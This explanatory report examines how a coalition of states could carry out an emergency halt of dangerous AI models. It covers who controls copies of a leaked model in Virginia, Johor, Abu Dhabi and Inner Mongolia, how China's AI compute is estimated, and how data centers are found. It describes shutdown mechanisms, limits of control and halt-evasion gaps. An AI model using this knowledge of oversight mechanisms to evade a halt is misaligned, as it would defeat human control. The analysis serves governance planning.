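# AI compute in countries that may not join an emergency halt

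## What an emergency halt would have to reach

An emergency halt is a coordinated order to stop training or running specified AI systems within hours or days. Plans for one mostly start from hardware because large AI models need specialized chips, and most of those chips are in data centers. The coalition is the group of states that order and enforce the halt. Uncovered compute is the AI chips that the coalition has neither the authority nor the technical means to stop.

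Suppose that the United States and its allies order a halt to a dangerous model that its developer runs in Virginia. Someone has also leaked the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and identical copies are running in the Malaysian state of Johor, in Abu Dhabi and in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia. Different people could switch off the copies in each place, and most of them do not work for the US government.

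### Four copies of one model

Even for the building in Virginia, which is on American soil, no American instrument written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a system in operation, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department instead used an export-control directive to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models of the AI company Anthropic. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to act, according to press coverage that Perez cites. This emergency stop worked because one company controlled access to both models and chose to comply.

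The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced that July, would supply the missing authority. The Department of Homeland Security would issue the order and the company would carry it out, with no direct government access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The bill covers only companies that offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it would not cover a small firm running the leaked copy in the building next door. Developers are also building their own ways to stop AI systems, but these work only on machines they control. OpenAI's responders, for example, must pause suspicious agent activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

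Johor is a harder case, as a dispute there shows. In November 2026 The Business Times, in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, relayed a New York Times report that the company Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips at a Johor data center on behalf of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. YTL Power, the Malaysian company behind the site, says it supplied space, power, cooling and connectivity, and denies reports that its data centers helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. If the New York Times is right, five parties answering to four governments have some power over a copy of an AI model running on those chips.

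| Party | What it can do to a running copy | In Johor | Government it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | Order the site shut, cut its electricity | Malaysia | Its own |
| Owner of the building | Cut power, cooling and network | YTL Power | Malaysia |
| Operator of the chips | Switch off servers, lock the tenant out | Speedmatrix, a subsidiary of Singapore's Megaspeed | Malaysia and Singapore |
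| Tenant | End its own jobs, delete the copy | Alibaba, reportedly | China |
| Chip vendor | Refuse new chips and support | Nvidia | United States |

A data center's building and the chips inside it often belong to different companies, so "owner" can mean two parties. In Johor, a lender also has a stake, because Speedmatrix pledged its IT equipment as collateral to a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba.

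The US government has direct authority over only the last row. Refusing to sell Nvidia's next chips would not stop a copy that is already running, and whether anyone could disable installed chips remotely is a separate dispute. The Malaysian government has authority over data centers in Malaysia but may not know which one to visit. Its trade minister admitted that his ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). An analyst in the same article added that colocation operators, who rent out space for other firms' servers, may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power.

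An emergency halt would have to restrict computing power within hours, much faster than US controls normally take effect. In response to the affair, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses chip exports, blacklisted Speedmatrix and six other companies, and Malaysia's investment agency began advising data centers not to host them. A separate US rule restricts overseas data centers from supplying significant computing power to Chinese firms. It gives operators 90 days to secure licenses, as The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants*.

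Whether the United States could order a shutdown in Abu Dhabi depends on who operates the site, because states claim jurisdiction over their own companies abroad as well as over their own territory. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) collected 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States and found that those with American operators made up 48% of the total investment value. This figure is a first approximation, since the data stop in the third quarter of 2024, investment is a rough proxy for computing power, and projects with no identifiable operator account for another 36% of the value. Richardson and colleagues also warn that a state can claim jurisdiction over a data center without controlling it. If an American cloud company runs the Abu Dhabi site, the US government can order the company's headquarters to shut the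 copy down, but the Emirati government can order the staff on site to keep it running.

If an Emirati company runs the site, Washington has to bargain with it. In 2024, the US government made the Emirati AI company G42 give up its stakes in Chinese firms to keep its access to Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. That kind of pressure depends on the company wanting to buy more chips, so it gives Washington little leverage over machines that are already running.

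The US government would have no leverage over an AI copy running in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images and company disclosures, lists an operational site near the regional capital, *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Huawei owns the chips there and, by Epoch AI's estimate, also designed them. At a second site, *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), Huawei probably designed the chips too, and ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, possibly owns and uses them. Every row of the table would read "China". Gruetzemacher (2026) writes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that loss of control that spreads across borders will require "either coordination or unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty". Stopping this copy would therefore require coordinating with China or violating its sovereignty.

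### Location, ownership, use, and two units

The company that owns a chip may differ from the company that runs work on it, and either may be based outside the country where the chip is located. For example, ByteDance, a Chinese company, planned to rent a cluster of about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. The cluster's owner is Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company with a Cayman Islands holding structure, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. This cluster would count as Chinese compute in a tally by user, but not in a tally by location. For a halt that must take effect within hours, location probably matters most, because the host state can send someone to the building.

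A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and total FLOP measures the size of a training run. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

A chip's speed in H100-equivalents (H100e) is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of an Nvidia H100, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Epoch AI puts Huawei Horinger at 81,000 H100e, though it believes the chips there are all Huawei's. The unit doesn't measure memory or networking, which can matter as much as arithmetic when thousands of chips work together.

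### Stopping training and stopping a model that already runs

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working together, so an order to stop training would only have to reach a few large sites. Running a finished model (inference) takes far fewer chips per copy. An order to stop every copy would therefore have to reach small sites too.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) treat restricting training, inference and post-training (further training of a finished model) as three separate capacities that a government might need. They argue that once a dangerous system exists, governance would have to concentrate on inference, and measures aimed at training would lose much of their relevance. This applies to the four copies, which would keep running even if all new training in the world stopped.

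An appendix to the paper lists what authorities would need for an emergency shutdown. First they would have to find the hardware running the model, perhaps by its internet address. They would also have to keep the model from spreading, for instance by making cloud companies and online financial services check who their customers are. Stock markets and power grids would need circuit breakers so that one failure does not bring down the rest. Barnett and colleagues call the shutdown itself relatively straightforward technically if the AI is confined to data centers. For an AI that has spread across personal computers, they suggest research into electromagnetic-pulse weapons, cyber weapons and shutting off parts of the electrical grid, but they do not know whether any of these would work.

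Halting a data center is relatively straightforward for a crew with access to the building, whether in Virginia or Inner Mongolia, but a crew in Inner Mongolia takes its orders from Beijing. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated controls applied at the data center itself as ready to use, and location tracking and usage controls built into the chips as lacking even functional prototypes. The methods that are ready to use therefore need cooperation on site.

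### A stop of days and a treaty of years

For a halt of a few days, only the chips already installed matter. Over years, factories add more chips and better algorithms get more out of each one. The computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a cluster one-ninth the size of a treaty's original cut-off, too small to matter when the treaty began, could be dangerous two years later.

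A government could need both kinds of halt in succession. Barnett and colleagues sketch a "Last-minute Wake-up" plan, in which world leaders do little until AI has caused substantial harm, respond to the acute emergency, and then set up a lasting global regime to monitor compute. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organization that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely. In November 2025 MIRI published draft text for such a regime in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

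The draft puts the United States and China at the head of a coalition, each with a veto. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a line that DeepSeek-V3 had already crossed. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. No one may keep more than 16 H100e together outside a declared and monitored site, and members get 120 days to find their larger clusters and move them into such sites. (The draft defines H100e by 16-bit arithmetic, which gives the same ratio for any chip that, like the H100, runs twice as fast at 8 bits.)

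The limit on cluster size helps enforce the limit on training size by making large runs slow. Sixteen H100s need about a week for 10^22 FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. By the same arithmetic, they would need about two years for 10^24 FLOP, long enough for inspectors to notice. If all of Huawei Horinger's estimated 81,000 H100e could work on a single run, they would finish a 10^24 FLOP run in well under a day. A coalition that missed one site of that size would leave enough compute to break the treaty's main rule many times over.

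The regime targets training, and Scher and colleagues concede that controlling inference would take more invasive measures. In an emergency halt, the regime would give a coalition a register of where the chips are and inspectors who have already been inside the sites. Without these, the coalition would have to start from estimates of where the chips are.

MIRI's case for including China rests on timing. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but enforced the halt nowhere else, the next developer in line would probably catch up in a couple of years. The six-month estimate reflects the gap between the two countries' models as of 2025, which can change. Such gaps also matter far more to a long pause than to an emergency halt, because a week's halt would shorten the US lead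 by about a week. An emergency halt requires the power to shut down machines in China.

MIRI argues that other states would then follow, because the United States and China have the influence to bring in nearly all of them by offering security and access to permitted AI infrastructure, and by imposing economic sanctions on holdouts. This is plausible over several years. The draft's main precedent, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons, as Scher and colleagues note. They also expect militarily and economically powerful states to join only where it suits their interests. Sanctions take far longer than a few days to change a government's mind, so an emergency halt can rely only on the countries that have already joined when the order is given.

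### Which states are unlikely to join

Calling a state "unlikely to join" is a judgment about how its government would behave in a crisis, which cannot be settled by counting chips. The states usually described this way differ considerably. China has its own chips, its own developers and a rivalry with the country ordering the halt, though it might stop for its own reasons. The Gulf states have large ambitions that depend on American hardware, so they have much to lose by defying Washington. Malaysia says it will not serve as a channel around export controls, and the main obstacle there may be that the ministry has no list of who is buying computing power, rather than that the government would refuse. Russia is already under heavy sanctions, so other countries have less left to threaten it with.

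The same government might also answer differently depending on what the order requires. Switching off a model that local banks and hospitals use every day is a much bigger request than postponing a training run for a week, particularly if the evidence of danger comes from the United States and is secret.

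## How national AI compute is estimated, and why published shares differ

No public register lists the world's AI chips, so a coalition that wanted to know how many would keep running in China during a halt would have to rely on indirect evidence. Published estimates put China's share of the world total between 5% and 15%. Most of this gap arises because some estimates include smuggled chips, or chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and others do not. The rest comes from differences in method. Researchers can work from chip makers' accounts, customs records, or lists of known data centers, or they can work backwards from the amount of computing that a country's AI models need.

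### Counting chips from company accounts

Nvidia seldom discloses how many chips of each type it sells, but it publishes its revenue every quarter. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (Josh You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from that revenue. Epoch takes Nvidia's data-center revenue, excluding networking equipment, and splits it among chip models using what Nvidia's executives tell investors. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price and converts the chips to H100e. Since almost every input is uncertain, Epoch repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation), and the results give a median and a 90% range.

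A small error in the assumed price can greatly change the estimated number of chips. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper-generation chips (mainly the H100 and H200) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates Hopper revenue at about $126 billion, which would mean 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000. The difference of 800,000 chips was about 4% of the world's AI compute at the time.

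Estimates for other companies require more guesswork. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and the chip company Broadcom has them made, so the estimate starts with Broadcom's revenue divided by a production cost plus an assumed profit margin of about 60%. For Amazon, Epoch AI counts roughly 1.3 million chips at two very large data centers and assumes these are about half of all chips of that model.

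For Huawei, Josh You and colleagues at Epoch AI have to rely on outside analysts, who disagree. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output of the Ascend 910C, its main AI chip, range from about 300,000 (Bloomberg) to 653,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI settled on about 600,000 because SemiAnalysis gives far more detail. Its 90% range for all of Huawei's 2025 chips, 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, is much narrower than the spread of the analysts' estimates. If Bloomberg is right, the true figure is about 230,000 H100e below Epoch AI's median and well outside its range.

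Estimating China's share of world sales requires deciding which chips went to Chinese buyers. US export controls have made this easier, because they led Nvidia and AMD to design special models for the Chinese market. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns the vast majority of these models to China, along with Huawei's chips. This method identifies a chip's owner but gives little information about where the chip is or who uses it. It also misses chips that reach China through intermediaries. A smuggled H100, for example, appears in Nvidia's accounts as a sale to a company in another country.

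### The world total and how fast it grows

Counted this way, the world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes about 5 million of these, roughly a quarter, to Google. An older figure of 15 million, still in circulation, comes from the first release of the sales data in January 2026, reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Nvidia's accounts at that time only went up to October 2025, which probably explains part of the difference.

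The estimated world total is uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, its researchers found in April 2026 that they had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category for other owners. The mistake had added about 1 million H100e to the world total in the ownership data, roughly as much as Epoch AI then attributed to all Chinese owners combined.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025. A more recent estimate, from an October 2026 item in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, covers only newly sold capacity and puts its doubling time at nine months, so each quarter's additions are about 2.5 times those of the same quarter a year earlier. That factor was roughly six in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

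These growth rates give a rough estimate for 2026. If the world's stock tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, about 13 million of that was new. Additions 2.5 times as large would bring another 33 million in 2026, for a total of around 40 million in the autumn and more than 50 million at the end of the year. Later data from Broadcom is consistent with this estimate. It shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, about a fifth of the extrapolated additions for all chips that quarter, and TPUs were also about a fifth of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

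Because the world's stock of AI chips is growing fast, a Chinese total from the end of 2025 should be compared with the world total for the same date. Dividing it by today's stock would make China's share look much smaller than it is. Sales figures also include chips that are not yet running. Vendors book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and installation can take weeks or months more. The growth rate implies that chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 made up more than a fifth of the stock at the end of the year, and many of them were probably not yet switched on.

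### Following chips through customs

Customs records can show which country a chip went to, regardless of who owns it. A researcher adds up the value of a country's chip imports, subtracts the value of its re-exports, and converts the result into a number of chips. Customs records don't include chips that a country makes and installs at home, so the researcher has to add those from another source.

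Customs records do not list AI chips separately. The product codes cover processors and computers of every kind, and they "cannot isolate GPUs or AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs", as the trade-data site World Trade Atlas warns. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, for example, uses a code for processors and controllers that covered $304 billion of world imports in 2023. Nvidia's entire revenue from data-center computing in roughly the same year was $38.9 billion. Even if all of that revenue had come from products imported once under this code, about seven-eighths of the imports by value would have been other goods.

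Import figures also include goods that are re-exported rather than installed. Hong Kong, the largest importer of processors in OEC's ranking, re-exports them. Two countries' records of the same trade may also differ. For 2024–25, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this pattern as consistent with smuggling.

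In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production data to estimate how much AI compute has ended up in each country since 2022. It puts 72% in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. That leaves about 18% for all other countries, including Japan, Britain, the Gulf states and Malaysia. Epoch AI's summary does not break down that remainder by country or specify whether China's 10% includes smuggled chips.

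The 72% customs figure is easy to confuse with the 71% of the world's AI compute owned by five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). Some of those companies' data centers are abroad, and other companies own chips on American soil. The customs figure is more useful for a halt because it measures compute by location.

### Adding up known clusters

Another approach is to list every large cluster of AI chips that can be identified from public information and add up their performance. In 2025, Epoch AI used this method and found that China had 15% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. However, the dataset covered only 10–20% of existing capacity, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

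A country's share of a partial list is accurate only if the researchers find the same fraction of clusters in every country. If they were half as likely to find a Chinese cluster as one elsewhere, a Chinese share of 15% on the list would correspond to a real share of 26%. If they were twice as likely, the real share would be 8%.

The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's cluster data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and information about China's computing infrastructure is scarce. Chinese secrecy may lead the data to understate China's share of global compute, but the data could also overstate it, because a list that covers a tenth or a fifth of the world's compute misses most American chips too. Coverage has since improved. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which uses satellite images and permits, covered 86 sites with an estimated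 44% of global AI compute.

Lists of clusters can also mix existing machines with announced ones. Rankings that circulate online list the United States at 39.7 million H100e. The whole world had about 20 million at the end of 2025, and the American share of 72% is roughly 14 million, so the figure cannot have been a count of installed chips. The rankings most likely add planned clusters to operating ones. Epoch AI's cluster data contain both, and the Federal Reserve charted them separately, counting clusters with no completion date under 2030. If growth continues as extrapolated above, the United States will have close to 40 million H100e around the end of 2026, which would match the rankings' figure by coincidence.

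### ChinaTalk's count of chips

The most detailed public attempt to count China's AI compute is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. Two writers worked separately and compared results only at the end. In the first part, Aqib Zakaria counted chips by adding up four sources of supply and estimated a total of about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

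| Source of supply | Median (H100e) | 90% range | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | How many A100 chips went to China before the 2022 controls |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Conversion to H100e, especially for Huawei |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | How much smuggling nobody has detected |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Who uses data centers outside China |

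Sellers' accounts and company reports support the first two rows, which Zakaria trusts most. For the other two, he had to run simulations based on press reports, tender documents and guesses. Such estimates change easily. He raised his median smuggling estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news broke of an alleged $2.6 billion scheme by executives of the server maker Supermicro. For rented chips, an estimate he calls "the mother of all uncertainties", he multiplied the known projects by a factor to account for undiscovered access.

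The published overall range seems to be a plain sum of the four individual ranges, since their low ends add up to 1.75 million and their high ends to 4.8 million. That is too wide if the four errors are independent, because all four numbers are unlikely to be at their lowest, or all at their highest, together. Combining them as independent errors would give a range of roughly 2.2 to 4 million. But neither range would account for a mistake that affects several rows at once, such as a wrong conversion rate.

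A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025 (one petaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second). An H100 performs about one petaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and two in 8-bit. If the officials meant 16-bit, their total equals about 1.6 million H100s, not far from the 1.8 million H100e that Zakaria counts inside China. If they meant 8-bit, it equals about 0.8 million. The reader did not specify the precision, so the speech only weakly supports Zakaria's count.

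### ChinaTalk's estimate from demand

Nick Corvino started instead from demand in the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, asking how many chips China would need to do the AI work it evidently does.

He first estimated that inference keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. By his estimate, 300 million occasional chatbot users need only about 1,000 H100e between them, while companies that build AI models into their own software need about 50,000. He reached the second figure by estimating American demand, largely from OpenAI's disclosures, and assuming that China's is 40% as large. Recommendation algorithms, surveillance, military uses and miscellaneous work make up about a third of the total, and he is least sure of these.

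Chips that serve users are idle some of the time, because traffic drops at night and operators keep spare capacity for peaks. Corvino assumed that 55% of them are busy at any moment, so 237,000 busy chips imply about 431,000 installed.

For training, he started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model and raised this by half, because he suspects Chinese labs of understating their use. He then estimated how many training runs of various sizes China's companies, state bodies and military carry out in a year, and reached a total of 298 million H100e-hours. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilization, each chip supplies 2,336 hours, so China needs about 128,000 H100e for training. Adding the inference chips brings the total to about 558,000 H100e, which he regards as the minimum.

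In the last step, Corvino assumed that only 20% of China's whole fleet is in use at any moment, since some chips are in transit, some clusters are new and some capacity is in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's count.

### How much the agreement proves

Corvino and Zakaria did not see each other's numbers, but the match is much less impressive than it looks. Corvino's 20% is an assumption based on conversations and the range that others commonly propose, and he considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible. His estimate would be 5.6 million H100e at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%, and almost any total that Zakaria was likely to find would have fallen between those two figures.

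The final division also appears to count idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all purchased chips that are running at a given moment. By his own figures, about 271,000 H100e are running on average, with 237,000 used for inference and 34,000 for training (298 million chip-hours spread over the 8,760 hours of a year). Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives 1.4 million, half his answer. He instead divided 558,000, a figure that already includes inference chips waiting for users and training clusters that are idle for eight months of the year. His result holds if 20% means that four out of five Chinese chips are not in service at all, but that would be strange while Chinese companies are smuggling in chips and renting about a million H100e abroad.

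Corvino allows that both estimates may be wrong "in ways that happen to equalize". His workload figures are more useful for setting a lower bound. If they are roughly right, China needs at least about half a million H100e for its current AI work, and the supply count is far above that. His method is less useful for forecasting. It gives between 5 and 22 million H100e for the end of 2026, depending on whether inference doubles or grows tenfold during the year, and he thinks the top of that range is improbable.

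ChinaTalk has since revised the supply-side estimate too. In April it put rented chips at more than a third of China's compute, but its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November 2026, puts them at about a fifth. The 2.8 million figure is probably right to within a factor of two. That is somewhat more accurate than ChinaTalk claims, which is to within an order of magnitude, but much less accurate than the match between the two estimates would suggest.

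### Reconciling the published shares

The four published figures for China's share look contradictory until one compares what went into them.

| China's share | Published by | Period | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Epoch AI, 2025 | Early 2025 | Performance of known AI supercomputers, by location | 80–90% of world capacity, in all countries |
| Just over 5% | Epoch AI, April 2026 | End of 2025 | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, by owner | Smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, smaller Chinese makers |
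| About an eighth (14% by division) | ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Early 2026 | All chips in China plus chips rented abroad | Nothing by design, though it also counts worn-out chips |
| About 10% | Epoch AI, October 2026 | Since 2022 | Customs records plus Chinese production, by location | Chips rented abroad; unclear for smuggled chips |

Most of the differences arise because the lower figures leave out some of China's compute. The lowest, just over 5%, is about 1.1 million H100e, assuming a world total of 20 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in another 660,000 by the end of 2025, or 3% of the world's compute. ChinaTalk counts about 200,000 more, or 1%, from Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei. Together, these put the chips inside China at between 9% and 10% of the world total. Chinese companies also rent roughly a million H100e abroad, which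 adds another 5% and raises the total to about 15%. ChinaTalk's own total is 14% because its smuggling estimate is lower.

Epoch AI's October summary leaves open whether its published 10% share includes smuggled chips, but this sum suggests that it probably includes most of them. The chips inside China come to 6% or 7% of the world total without smuggled chips, and close to 10% with them. Customs data could capture smuggled chips if Chinese officials recorded them on arrival, as they apparently did with the servers from Malaysia. This remains an inference, partly because the October figure may include chips that China imported legally in 2026.

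Epoch AI replaced the 5% ownership figure on 30 April 2026, three weeks after publishing it, when it added smuggled Nvidia chips to the database behind it.

The 15% figure for early 2025 matches the sum above only by coincidence, since it excludes rented chips, which the sum includes, and describes an earlier date. According to Epoch AI, China's share of chips by owner has fallen over time, so a higher share then is unsurprising. But coverage is too thin to treat the drop from 15% to 10% as a measurement of China's decline.

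For an emergency halt, the 10% figure is the best available estimate of the compute that only the Chinese government could switch off. ChinaTalk's 14% counts the compute Chinese companies can use, about a third of which was in other countries, where a host government could cut the power. Any other countries that stay out of the coalition hold part of the 18% outside both the United States and China, but much of that 18% belongs to countries that might well join.

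### Where H100-equivalents mislead

All of these shares are based on chips' peak arithmetic speed, which can be the wrong measure for running models. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read much of the model from its memory, so a chip with fast memory can run models well even if its arithmetic is slow.

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after the United States tightened its limits on the arithmetic power of exported chips in October 2023. The H20 has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power but unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at serving users. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e. If each counted as one H100, China's total in the April supply count would rise from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million. Anyone planning an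 order to stop every running copy of a model should probably assume a total closer to the higher figure.

Estimates may instead overstate the compute from Huawei's chips. The 910C contributes about 500,000 H100e to ChinaTalk's count, more than any other chip inside China. It has no published 8-bit rating, so Josh You and colleagues assumed that it runs about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. It is also uncertain whether real workloads get near the rated speed. Based on a study of job postings, Epoch AI guesses that Chinese labs often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw data. If a halt covered only frontier training, China would therefore have less relevant compute outside it than the H100e total implies.

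In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI. China's share could be higher or lower on such an index, because its H20s would count for more, but so would Nvidia's newest systems, most of which are in the United States.

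## Finding the data centers behind a national total

A national total shows a coalition how much compute a halt would miss, but not where that compute is. If Beijing agreed to stop its largest AI systems for a week, the United States would need a list of sites to check whether they had stopped. If Beijing refused, anyone trying to stop a particular machine would also need to know its location.

Only a small part of China's estimated compute is at sites whose location and estimated size are both public. Epoch AI puts Huawei's campus at Horinger at 81,000 H100e. Globaia's (2026) copy of Epoch AI's data puts Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, northwest of Beijing, at about 32,000. Together they make up around 6% of the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counted inside China in April 2026, and probably a smaller share of today's larger stock. Including other known sites would raise the share, but outsiders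 have weaker evidence of what they contain.

Chinese officials disclose more about regions. The National Data Administration says ten clusters of data centers held over 80% of the country's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to OKDiario's *Bajo tierra, en cuevas, y entrenando también inteligencia artificial*. Local authorities in Horinger, one of the ten, report 62 data center projects and 146,000 petaFLOP/s of AI compute, according to El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026). They probably mean 16-bit arithmetic, in which case the total equals about 148,000 H100s and Huawei's campus would be a little over half of it. In 8-bit arithmetic, the total would equal only 74,000 H100s, less than Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's campus alone.

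A foreign analyst therefore knows where to look for most of China's AI compute. If the official share is right, the remaining fifth would be up to 360,000 H100e spread across the rest of the country, more than four times the compute at Huawei's campus.

### What satellite images show

AI chips turn electricity into heat, so large sites usually need cooling equipment outside the building. Analysts look for this equipment along with rows of backup generators and a substation. Together, these features distinguish AI data centers from warehouses and factories, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. In China, a plain rectangular building often covers the substation, but the cables coming out of the building are still visible.

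Satellite images can also show whether a site is running. Satellites record different colors at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves a colored smear. At Horinger, Epoch AI also looked for parked cars and for water vapor above the cooling towers. At Zhangbei, snow in the fan openings of some chillers in December 2025 suggested those units were off, since warm air would have melted it. These signs could help a coalition check whether a known site had obeyed a halt. But an operator could leave the fans turning, and a satellite has to pass over at the right time in clear weather. Epoch AI's record of Horinger includes only seven high-resolution images.

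Finding an unknown site is harder. Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from a news report, a company statement or a social media post, and only then searches the area. In late 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. Its coverage grew to an estimated 46% in December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. It warns that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. Some larger sites are also hard to measure from above, because a standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside.

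### Power supply

Data centers of 100 MW or more need large transformers, heavy switchgear and sometimes a new substation, according to the think tank IFP. Their transmission lines are visible even in public satellite images, as Scher and colleagues point out. Electricity meters would give a better record of how much power a site uses, but the state owns China's main grid companies, so a foreign government would need Beijing's help or espionage to get the readings.

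Meter readings can also miss power that a site generates itself, though some sources of that power, such as wind farms, are easy to see. Envision, a Chinese wind-turbine maker, is building a data center campus called Galaxy in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. It wants its own wind farms to supply more than 60% of the electricity for the first two phases, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*.

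Even an exact power figure is of little use for estimating computing capacity without knowing which chips are installed. Zhangbei and Horinger have almost the same power capacity for computing equipment, 169 and 170 MW, but Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has two and a half times as much compute because it believes Zhangbei uses Nvidia's H20, which is slow at arithmetic.

### Permits, tenders and procurement records

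In the United States, air-quality permits often list a data center's backup generators and their capacity. Epoch AI has less evidence for Horinger, but a local government announcement showed that one building had passed a completion filing around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI added three months for installing servers and projected that the building would open in late December.

Documents like these describe plans, which may be much larger than what exists. Envision says the Galaxy campus can support a million GPUs, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). When SemiAnalysis analysts visited the first phase in September, it had 120 MW, enough for roughly 80,000 H100s.

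Procurement records can identify the chips in a data center, which satellite images cannot. According to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), Reuters examined more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, contracts and company documents and found projects worth over $3.2 billion involving Nvidia chips under US export restrictions. The buyers included universities and regional computing centers as well as large technology companies, and many of their facilities would be difficult to identify in satellite images.

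The $3.2 billion total includes buildings and power systems, and some of the projects do not exist yet. One site in the northwestern province of Gansu was due to receive thousands of Nvidia chips by the end of 2026, but Reuters could not establish whether they had arrived. At Epoch AI's standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, $3.2 billion would pay for about 84 MW, or some 58,000 H100s. Chinese construction costs and black-market chip prices could raise or lower that number, but it is much smaller than Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents. Most buyers of restricted chips probably do not publish tenders.

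### Human sources

People who work at a site or visit it can provide information that images and documents lack, especially the names of the companies inside. CNN reporters in Ulanqab saw the names of Huawei, the video platform Kuaishou and the data center company VNET on the buildings, according to Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*. Analysts suspected that the AI company DeepSeek was also planning a site in the city because it had advertised a job for a data center engineer there.

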